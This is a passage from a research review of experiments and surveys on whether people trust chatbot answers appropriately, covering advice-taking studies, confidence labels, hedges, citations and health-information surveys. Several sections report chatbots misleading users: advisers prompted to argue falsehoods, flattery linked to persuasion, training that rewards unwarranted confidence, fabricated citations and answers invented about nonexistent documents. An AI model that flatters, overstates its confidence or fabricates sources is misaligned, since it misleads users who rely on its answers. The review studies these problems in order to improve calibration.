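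The pattern is older than chatbots. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke of an expert system, a program that gives advice based on rules from specialists. Information about the system helped people judge its reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. One exception is a 2008 study of a device for telling friend from foe in combat, in which people who knew how reliable the device was relied on it more than people who didn't. That information was about performance, which users can apply directly.

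### Learning from a chatbot's mistakes

Even someone who knows nothing about AI could learn from experience which chatbots to believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with over 1,000 participants.

Each person first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two options and stating their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same scale. The person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change the answer after each conversation. In most cases the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular option, whether or not it was correct.

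The adviser established a track record over the first four conversations. A helpful adviser argued for the correct answer every time, a mixed one half the time and an unhelpful one never. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then adopted its answer.

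| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | AI | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | AI | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 | human | yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

People who received feedback followed the helpful AI far more often than the unhelpful one, but the AI's track record made no detectable difference to people who didn't. In the third experiment, people without feedback followed the unhelpful AI more often than the helpful one (48% versus 38%), but the gap is small enough to be chance. That experiment is the best evidence that feedback was responsible, because the researchers randomly decided who received it, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times.

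The figures are lower in the third experiment because participants were harder to persuade on its last question. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant had answered with little confidence. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the AI always argued for the false answer. So the 67% who followed the helpful AI all switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Only 38% did so without feedback. Knowing that the AI had been right four times made participants more likely to follow it the first time it was wrong.

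This counts as overreliance, but their trust was not unreasonable. Suppose a participant starts with no idea how accurate the adviser is, so that every rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. After it has been right *s* times out of *n*, she should expect it to be right next time with probability

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Four right answers give a probability of 5/6, or odds of 5 to 1, that the adviser is right. Four wrong ones give 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5. She must combine these odds with her own belief. Of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, and feedback had just shown her that two of her own four confident answers were wrong. If she knew the 45% figure, she would start with odds of 45 to 55 that the opposite answer was right. The helpful adviser's disagreement multiplies these odds by 5, so she should give its answer a probability of about 80%. With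 the unhelpful adviser, the probability is about 14%. She should therefore follow the helpful adviser and ignore the unhelpful one, as most people did.

People without feedback treated both advisers alike, but it would be unfair to call them gullible, because they had much less to go on. They did pick up some clues. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, but 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who had resisted several false claims didn't come to distrust the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

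Feedback didn't always help enough, either. In the first experiment, people rated the unhelpful AI 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% adopted its answer. They were unsure of their own answers on that question, and about 40% would have switched by chance, but the AI had been wrong on all four previous two-option questions, so its advice was mainly a reason to choose the other option. Participants also couldn't tell whether the AI was making honest errors or had been instructed to mislead them.

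People who claimed more expertise in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but they were no harder to talk out of an answer. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

In the third experiment, 42% of people who had a conversation with the AI adopted its answer at the end, compared with 17% of those who got only a one-line message stating the answer. This fits Heersmink and colleagues' worry about conversational answers, though the conversations also contained arguments and calculations that the one-line messages lacked. Flattery was correlated with successful persuasion, even when the researchers looked only at the AI's opening message. But they did not vary flattery at random, so it may not be what persuaded people.

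### How far the results apply

All the evidence about missing feedback comes from the first three experiments, whose participants were psychology undergraduates at one American university. The fourth used adults from an online panel, but all of them received feedback. Nobody earned anything for a correct answer, and the five conversations took place in one sitting.

Jones and colleagues also deliberately chose hard questions. In a trial run, students got 47% of them right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. People who know so little about a question have good reason to defer to a fluent adviser. A nurse asking about a drug she gives every day might notice a mistake without help. There was some support for this in the experiments, where people who were more confident in a correct answer were harder to persuade of a falsehood, but users mostly ask chatbots about things they don't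 know.

The advisers were also unusual, since a commercial chatbot that is wrong every time would soon lose its customers. In practice, users need to tell a good chatbot from a slightly worse one. A chatbot with 95% accuracy answers four questions in a row correctly about 81% of the time, compared with about 41% for one with 80% accuracy. Four rounds of feedback can be enough for users to identify an adviser that is always wrong, but they learn little about a difference of this size, which would matter a great deal to someone asking about medicines.

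Outside the laboratory, whether and how soon users find out if an answer was right depends on the subject. A programmer finds out within seconds whether a chatbot's code runs. Dana, the tenant who asked about her rent, may find out only if she and her landlord have a dispute, and someone who asks about diet may never know. The programmer may then trust the chatbot on health or law because its code worked. Philosophers regard a track record as one of the best ways to judge an expert, but users can't build one from answers they can't check.

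### AI advisers and human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other participants as advisers. Across all five conversations, including those in which people had agreed with the adviser from the start, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. Among people who disagreed in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, 83% adopted the AI's answer and 50% adopted the human's.

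Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI tends to start high and fall when people see mistakes, rather than building up from a low level. This fits most of their data, but a record of correct answers may also increase trust. When they compared conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be right, its success rose from 74% at the start to 90% after four correct answers. They had not planned this comparison, and another version of it was inconclusive.

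The human advisers were members of the same online panel, not experts. They were told to argue for an option they often believed to be wrong, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. A comparison with doctors or physics teachers might give a different result. In the second study in *AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 1,059 people read about nanoparticles in sunscreen and considered a scientist more trustworthy than a chatbot.

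A preference for machines can't explain the 83% and 65% either. The AI probably did better because its arguments were better. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of adviser they had. Most of those talking to the AI guessed correctly, but 53% of those talking to a human thought it was an AI, and they were about as likely to be persuaded as the rest.

### The missing test of secrecy

The claim that secrecy about models and training data causes unwarranted trust needs a more direct test. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares how many right and wrong answers people accept when one group uses a chatbot they know to be closed and another uses one they know to be open. Nor does anyone seem to have given users real information about a chatbot's training data and then measured how much they rely on the chatbot.

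In their first study, Greussing and colleagues told some of their 508 participants that a chatbot's training data were uncertain. This did not significantly affect how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its information about sunscreen. Their existing attitudes mattered more. But the warning gave no details about the data, and the study measured participants' ratings rather than how much they relied on the chatbot.

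Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave 199 computer science students a tutor based on GPT-4 and showed some of them its full system prompt, which companies usually hide. The students answered a difficult question about databases alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. On average, their scores fell by a tenth of the available marks because the tutor often gave bad advice, yet their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Those who had read the system prompt changed as many answers as the others, but their confidence rose less.

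Reading the prompt or a summary of it also led students to expect the tutor to be more helpful, and they were more disappointed afterwards. The prompt described what the tutor was supposed to do, which is a poor guide to what it could do. When the researchers asked students what else they would have liked to know, some wanted figures on how well the tutor performed.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give everyone the same answers, some right and some wrong, with more of the wrong ones in subjects that the training data covered thinly. They could tell one group that the company keeps its data secret, tell another that the data are public, and show a third which subjects the data cover well and badly. If each person judged one wrong answer, detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 45% would take about 1,600 people per group, or fewer if each judged several. This is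 feasible, since experiments in the field have already had over 2,000 participants.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether secrecy itself affects trust. Judging by the ratings that Ashoori and Weisz collected, people who hear about the secrecy might well trust the chatbot less. Companies would then benefit from secrecy only as long as users don't think about it. The third group matters more to Heersmink and colleagues' argument that users need to know about the data to judge where a chatbot is weak. If that group rejected more of the wrong answers and kept accepting the right ones, hidden data would be an obstacle to calibrated trust. If it became more trusting or more suspicious of all answers, publishing the data would do ordinary users little direct good.

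## Experiments on confidence labels, sources and repeated answers

If a chatbot marked the answers most likely to be wrong, users would have less need to know where its training data are sparse. These marks are called factuality indicators. They include labels like "low confidence", percentages, hedges like "I'm not sure, but", and links to sources. A good indicator makes people accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones. Some experimenters have not counted how many wrong answers people accepted or how many right ones they rejected.

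### What a model needs before it can disclose its confidence

A model can mark its doubtful answers only if something in its calculations differs between its right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the term "discrimination" for the ability to tell the two apart. Calibration requires only that, for example, answers given with 60% confidence be right 60% of the time. If a model gets 60% of all questions right and attaches "60%" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its labels don't help users decide which answers to reject.

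The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |cₘ − aₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total, cₘ is the group's average confidence and aₘ is its accuracy.

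Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers. It labels 60 of them 90%, but only 45 of these are right, so their accuracy is 75% and the gap is 0.15. It labels the other 40 answers 60%, and 24 of them are right, so there is no gap. Then

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The chatbot got 69 answers right in all, so labelling every answer 69% would reduce its ECE to zero. Researchers therefore measure discrimination separately, with the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The chatbot's original labels score only 0.58.

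Yona and colleagues found that real models usually have an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, which is too low to remove most errors without also losing many right answers. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that got 25% of questions wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer when unsure, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. On 1,000 questions, that means losing 390 of 750 right answers to suppress at least 200 of 250 wrong ones. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of its right answers.

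Yona and colleagues would rather have the model give these answers with a hedge. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one. They consider this feasible because the model only has to report its own state, not find out what is true. But if a model dated the Mona Lisa to 1815 every time, its confident tone would meet their standard and still mislead the user.

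ECE also suits some answers better than others because it comes from classification, where a model picks one label and is either right or wrong. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that such measures miss many failures of current models, particularly when a model must decide whether to act, gather evidence or ask for help. A page of advice about tenancy law may contain 20 claims, and a single percentage can't show which are doubtful.

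### Output probabilities and stated confidence

Researchers can calculate a model's confidence from its output probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in two ways in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's probabilities for the letters A to D and scaled them to add up to one. For short answers, they gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Outsiders can't always get these probabilities from closed models.

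Alternatively, the model can state its confidence in words or as a percentage, which requires no access to its probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found this less accurate, but there are exceptions. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports one team's finding that training on human feedback had made models' output probabilities less well calibrated and their stated percentages better calibrated.

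Stated confidence also depends on factors unrelated to the answer. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. The models' calibration varied drastically between roles. Across all the tests, calibration errors reached 44%. Some models used phrases like "I'm sure" more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

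The researchers suspect that models partly copy habits from their training text. In the text collections they searched, "100%" was especially common in newspaper articles, where people often say they are completely certain, and "50%" was common in books and Reddit comments. They could not check whether the models were trained on these collections, because the companies keep their training data secret.

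Another disadvantage of words is that people disagree about what they mean. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

### What users infer from an ordinary answer

Chatbots usually give no explicit confidence, so users have to guess it from the text. Steyvers and colleagues asked 122 Americans to read a model's answers with its explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities:

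| Model and type of question | Model's AUC | Participants' AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities helped identify wrong answers, but very little of that information reached the participants. These models are now old, though newer ones also leave their probabilities out of the text.

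Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This finding is less convincing, because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the selected questions right and PaLM 2 got 50%. Someone used to a chatbot that did better on everyday questions would have overestimated its accuracy here even if her usual trust in it was sensible. The choice of questions can't as easily explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

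In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers told the models to open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People were more confident in an answer when the opening phrase was more confident and when the explanation was longer. But the long explanations made them no better at spotting errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the opening phrase.

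The team then selected cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. This analysis was a simulation based on existing ratings, so no participant had used a chatbot whose hedges matched its confidence throughout.

Even in the matched cases, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could tell that the model's answer was doubtful, but they didn't know a better one. A tenant at home could look up the rule, so a good hedge might help her more than it helped them.

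### "I'm not sure, but..."

People react strongly to some hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer introduced by various phrases:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Small differences could easily be chance, but the difference between 4% and 92% is far too large for that.

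A reaction this strong can do more harm than good. If the chatbot in the ECE example introduces its 40 less certain answers with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and users accept 4% of them, they avoid about 15 of the 16 wrong answers but also reject about 23 of the 24 right ones. That may be acceptable if they look up the answer elsewhere, but not if they give up or guess.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a pre-registered experiment on hedging, in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from a language model. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance and made people's answers more accurate, so participants gained more by rejecting wrong answers than they lost by rejecting right ones. An impersonal hedge about "uncertainty" worked less well. Kim and colleagues concluded that companies should test such wording on users before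 releasing a model widely.

Using "I" in a hedge seems to help people notice that an answer is doubtful, which weakens the case for chatbots to stop using the pronoun, as some critics want. Users may also take "I'm not sure" to be about that particular answer, and read an impersonal hedge as a routine disclaimer.

### Labels, percentages and source icons

The largest study of factuality indicators is *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), which combines interviews, a survey and an experiment. Four of the six researchers did the work while at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

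The team began in March 2025 by interviewing eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "85% confident" would mean:

- The answer has an 85% chance of being right.
- 85% of the statements in the answer are right.
- 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites.
- The system has already checked the answer.

Some people switched between these readings during a single interview. The differences affect whether people look for errors. If an answer about a medicine contains 20 statements, someone with the second reading will expect three of them to be wrong and may look for them, while someone with the last reading won't look. As one participant said of a confident answer, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

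In May 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. The rest checked some of the time, most commonly by looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources or seeing what other people had written. The least common methods were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots. People may exaggerate how often they check, because checking sounds responsible.

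About 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes and 42% for role-playing and games. Although 81% had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, about 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy. The Steyvers experiments suggest that many of them overestimated this ability.

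For the experiment, in June 2025, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a conversation with a chatbot. It answered a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right for some people and wrong for others. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Participants saw no indicator or one of five:

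- a text label giving high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. The same participants also gave right answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The labels therefore affected people's judgement about as much as the truth of the answers did, although the researchers had assigned them regardless of whether the answers were right. If every right answer had been labelled high-confidence and every wrong one low-confidence, the two effects would probably have added up to a gap of about 0.3 points between right and wrong answers, which is an improvement but still small on a five-point scale.

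The type of indicator made even less difference. The text label and the source icons produced the most trust, significantly more than the percentages, which most interviewees had preferred. But Warren and colleagues found that ratings with an indicator often did not differ from ratings without one. People trusted the medical answers least, whatever indicator they saw.

After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had any significant effect on trust. People who had seen some mark of confidence raised their trust by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and lowered it by 1.42 if it was wrong. A confidence label can be expected to lose its influence once people know the truth, so the lack of effect at this stage is weaker evidence against the indicators than their small effects beforehand.

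Trust fell especially far when a wrong answer came with high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers prefer cautious indicators. These would protect users from some wrong answers, but if a chatbot marked too many good answers as doubtful, users would reject those answers or learn to ignore the indicators.

The experiment can't show which outcome is more likely, because participants never had to accept or reject anything. They saw only one answer, couldn't open the sources and had no chance to learn whether the labels were usually right.

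### Uncertainty by answer, step and word

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, counted both kinds of mistake. They gave 192 Americans, most with university degrees, eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on uncertain words.

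| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| each word | 88.6% | 57.3% |

None of the displays clearly helped. People who saw a score for the whole answer accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones, though these differences could be due to chance. Highlighting individual words significantly increased overall agreement with the model, so people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. Each group got between 62% and 66% of the questions right, and the differences between groups were not significant.

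People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps were less likely to look at evidence from outside the model. They opened links about 0.32 times per question, compared with 0.56 in the group without any display, and did fewer web searches. Their accuracy didn't suffer noticeably. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that participants treated the diagram itself as a kind of check. A company that wants users to verify answers should be wary of displays that give them the impression they have already done so.

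The scores were probably poor. The researchers did not try to calibrate them fully, because they wanted to test what current models might display, and such models are often overconfident. Each word's score was 1 − *p*, where *p* was the model's probability for the word it had written. This can be misleading, since a model may split its probability between "large" and "big" without any uncertainty about the facts, or write a wrong dose with a probability close to one.

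The three displays also used different graphics and different methods of calculating uncertainty, so the results can't show that detail itself was responsible. But they show that adding uncertainty information to an answer isn't necessarily safer than leaving it out.

### Ten answers at once

A chatbot could answer the same question several times, instead of reporting uncertainty, so the user can see whether the answers agree. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested this with 19 people from one university, nearly all of them students. Each considered one question with a single answer from GPT-4, with ten answers, and with ten answers in which colours marked similar sentences. The number of answers had no significant effect on trust or on how human the system seemed, but with so few people, the experiment could have missed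 even a fairly large effect.

In the interviews, some participants said they trusted the model less when its answers conflicted. One said that without the other answers, "I'm more inclined to trust it because I don't know any better." Others took agreement as proof that an answer was right. One said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another thought that differing answers showed how much the model knew.

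Agreement is weaker evidence than these participants assumed. One question was a logic puzzle about three women. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and Clarissa, who has a brother, is the youngest in hers. The task is to work out who has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers in one set began by naming Keira, who can't have an elder sibling.

Ten answers from one model are even less independent than answers from two different chatbots. Asking one model the same question ten times shows whether its answer changes, which is the kind of uncertainty Yona and colleagues want chatbots to express. Repetition should therefore help users reject answers that change, but it will make them more confident in errors the model repeats. Swoopes and colleagues asked what would happen if a model produced the wrong answer more often than the right one, but they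 did not measure how many right and wrong answers people accepted.

### Sources that nobody opens and sources that don't support the claim

Unlike a confidence score or a repeated answer, a link gives users evidence from outside the model. They benefit fully only if they open the link, the page exists, and it supports what the chatbot wrote.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first asked people to think aloud as they used a chatbot. How much people relied on an answer depended partly on its explanation, any contradictions in the explanation, and its sources. The team then ran a pre-registered experiment with 308 people. According to Warren and colleagues, sources made participants more confident in their own final answers and seemed to make the chatbot's answers more credible. Checking the sources helped people judge when they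 could rely on the chatbot, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

Sources that make an answer more credible just by being there are a problem if people don't open them. Warren and colleagues report that people often don't, and one of their interviewees admitted to skipping sources when in a rush. Still, when Liao and Sundar offered people an optional verification button, nearly half clicked it.

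In an invented example, a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and a user accepts 80% of each, or 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones. The company then adds links to sources, which make the chatbot look more credible, so she accepts 90% of the answers she doesn't check. She opens the links for a fifth of the answers, including 20 of the wrong ones, and the linked pages reveal 14 of those errors. She accepts about 77 of the other 86 wrong answers, only about three fewer than before, but she also accepts at least 90 more right answers. Sources may therefore be worth having even if they prevent few errors, and counting only the wrong answers she accepts would miss this benefit.

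A chatbot may also cite a page that says something different, or one that doesn't exist. Several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees had come across fake or inaccessible links. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered incorrectly 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Newer chatbots may do better, but users can't tell whether a citation is good without opening it.

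Developers can make claims easier to check by showing the relevant passage from the source beside each one, a design the interviewees liked. Reading the passage takes less effort than finding one sentence on a long page, though the user has to trust that the passage is genuine and that its context doesn't change its meaning.

A chatbot's explanations of why a claim is true or false can also lead to unwarranted trust. Si, Goyal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Those with explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Giving people arguments on both sides reduced this overreliance. However, neither these people nor those given both explanations and search results did significantly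 better than people with only a search engine.

### The incentive to sound confident

Developers have reasons to make chatbots sound surer than they should. A chatbot that often hedges or declines to answer may seem less capable than one that always gives a definite answer. Yona and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, write that companies are often unwilling to give up many right answers to avoid wrong ones.

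Training can produce the same bias unintentionally. When people compare two answers, they may prefer the more decisive one, and a model trained on their choices will learn to sound decisive. Ulmer and colleagues cite research on the programs that score a model's answers during this training. The programs scored plain statements higher than statements with phrases like "I'm certain", and gave hedged statements negative scores. Adding a hedge could therefore lower a model's score even when the hedge was justified.

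In the Warren experiment, people lost about three times as much trust after a wrong answer as they gained after a right one, and confident errors reduced trust the most. This suggests that companies have a commercial reason to make their chatbots honest. But participants lost trust because the researchers told them when an answer was wrong. Companies have less to lose from a chatbot that sounds confident on subjects where users rarely discover mistakes, and those are the subjects where users most need a warning.

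Outside testers could change this without access to the model's weights or training data. If a chatbot displayed its confidence, they could ask it 1,000 medical questions and compare the confidence labels with how often the answers were right. If answers labeled "90%" were right only 75% of the time, the company would have a public error to explain. The testers would also need to publish the AUC for each subject, since good calibration alone is easy to fake.

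## Surveys and case reports

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the questions and knew which answers were wrong. Surveys and court records provide less controlled evidence, but they concern people who asked chatbots their own questions and faced the consequences.

### What Americans say about accuracy

In February, 49% of American adults used chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). By June, the share was 51% (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026).

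In February Pew also asked the 2,502 non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots. 45% said "I don't trust them to give accurate information" was a major reason, and 30% said it was a minor one. Surveys of users therefore leave out many of the people who distrust chatbots most, and will make the public look more trusting than it is.

Pew asked users whether they enjoy chatbots and feel confident using them, but none of the questions it has published from that survey asks how far they believe the answers. It came closer in October 2025, in a survey of 5,111 adults about health. The wording, given in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026), was: "how accurate is the health information you get from each of the following?" People rated only the sources they used, and 1,057 rated chatbots. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get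 Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, compare the results:

| Source | Extremely or very accurate | Somewhat accurate | Not too or not at all accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and other providers | 65% | 30% | 4% |
| Major health websites | 48% | 42% | 9% |
| Chatbots | 18% | 58% | 23% |
| Social media | 7% | 44% | 47% |

Judging by these ratings, users don't regard chatbots as authorities. But most chose the middle answer, "somewhat accurate", which is hard to interpret because it could mean right 95% of the time or 60%. And without knowing how accurate the answers were, nobody can say whether these users trusted them too much or too little.

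Among people who often got health information from chatbots, 45% called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users, according to Pew Research Center's online chapter on chatbots. Frequent users may have learned that the answers are good, or people who already trusted chatbots may use them more. Experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that experience without feedback teaches people little about an adviser's reliability, and half of the adults in Pew's survey said they found it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information is accurate.

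In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults whether they used chatbots for any of eight health-related reasons, and 34% said they did (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Of these 1,306 people, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful.

This 47% and the 18% who called chatbots highly accurate come from surveys that were eight months apart and defined users differently, so the gap doesn't show that people find chatbots useful without believing them. Helpfulness also differs from accuracy, since a patient can find a chatbot's explanation of her lab results very helpful and still ask her doctor about them. The stakes are higher for the 15% of adults who use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor at all. If a chatbot wrongly reassures one of them, she may miss the appointment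 at which a doctor would have caught the mistake.

### Following health advice and checking it

None of these Pew questions covers what people did with an answer. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Yun and Bickmore surveyed 297 people from several countries in May 2024, recruiting them through a website that pays research participants. They asked participants whether they had cross-checked the information from each source they had used in the past year, and whether they had followed its advice.

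| Source | Users | Cross-checked | Followed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Health apps | 54 | 11.3% | 58.5% |
| Voice assistants, such as Siri | 24 | 12.5% | 41.7% |

People checked and followed information from chatbots less often than information from search engines, health websites, social media and forums. The low rate of checking suggests overtrust, but the low rate of following suggests caution. Yun and Bickmore lean towards caution as the explanation, but the figures don't show which is right.

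The most worrying group is the people who followed advice without checking it, but the totals don't show exactly how large it was. The chatbot percentages fit 62 answers, so one person probably skipped the questions. Of the 62, 12 checked the advice and 30 followed it. Between 18 and 30 people (29% to 48%) therefore followed it unchecked, depending on how many of the 12 who checked also followed it. The same calculation for search engines gives 14% to 51%, so chatbot users may have been more or less careless than search engine users.

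A person who ignores a chatbot's advice has no need to check it. People also brought different questions to each source. Among chatbot users, 27% had asked about medication, compared with 51% of search engine users. They may have checked chatbots less because less depended on the answer. The survey also counted a person who followed one piece of advice in a year the same as one who followed fifty.

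The survey included so few chatbot users that the true rate of checking could easily be anywhere from 11% to 31%. It is better evidence that stated trust poorly predicts behaviour. The median trust rating was 4 out of 5 for every source, yet people were more than four times as likely to check information from a search engine as information from a health app.

*Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* reports another survey, of 2,002 American adults. They found chatbots more human and less biased than search engines, but also less useful and less relevant. About a third had used chatbots for health questions, and 62% of this group still usually started with a search engine.

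### People who have met false answers

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience of ChatGPT's hallucinations, which are false but plausible answers. Among the 187 who used such systems, 68% said they had encountered one, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one.

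Unchanged trust isn't necessarily a bad sign, because some participants had been sceptical from the start. A few people seem to have lost trust when they read an example of a hallucination in the questionnaire, rather than through everyday use. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust", and worried about all the texts ChatGPT had already summarised for them.

Ryser and colleagues conclude that users calibrate their trust to the situation. Many participants said they were more careful when an answer mattered. One trusted ChatGPT completely if a mistake would do no harm, but only "70-80%" if the answer had to be right. This is a sensible way to decide when to check an answer, but it isn't calibrated trust, because higher stakes don't make a chatbot less accurate.

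Some participants looked for signs of error in the answers themselves, and one described following a "gut instinct" when an answer seemed strange. Similarly, slightly less than half of the students' comments in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) described noticing a hallucination because the answer was inconsistent, illogical or unexpected. These methods catch nonsense, but they would miss a wrong dose that looks like a normal dose. People who say they have never received a false answer may not have noticed one.

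Even people looking for errors can miss them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics on the research team assessed answers from four chatbots. One question asked about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway, based on other UNESCO documents. None of the three reported a problem. This failure is milder than it sounds because the answer got the main point right, and three people can't represent users in general. The assessors also tended to give higher ratings to longer answers and to answers with more references, even when the references were poor.

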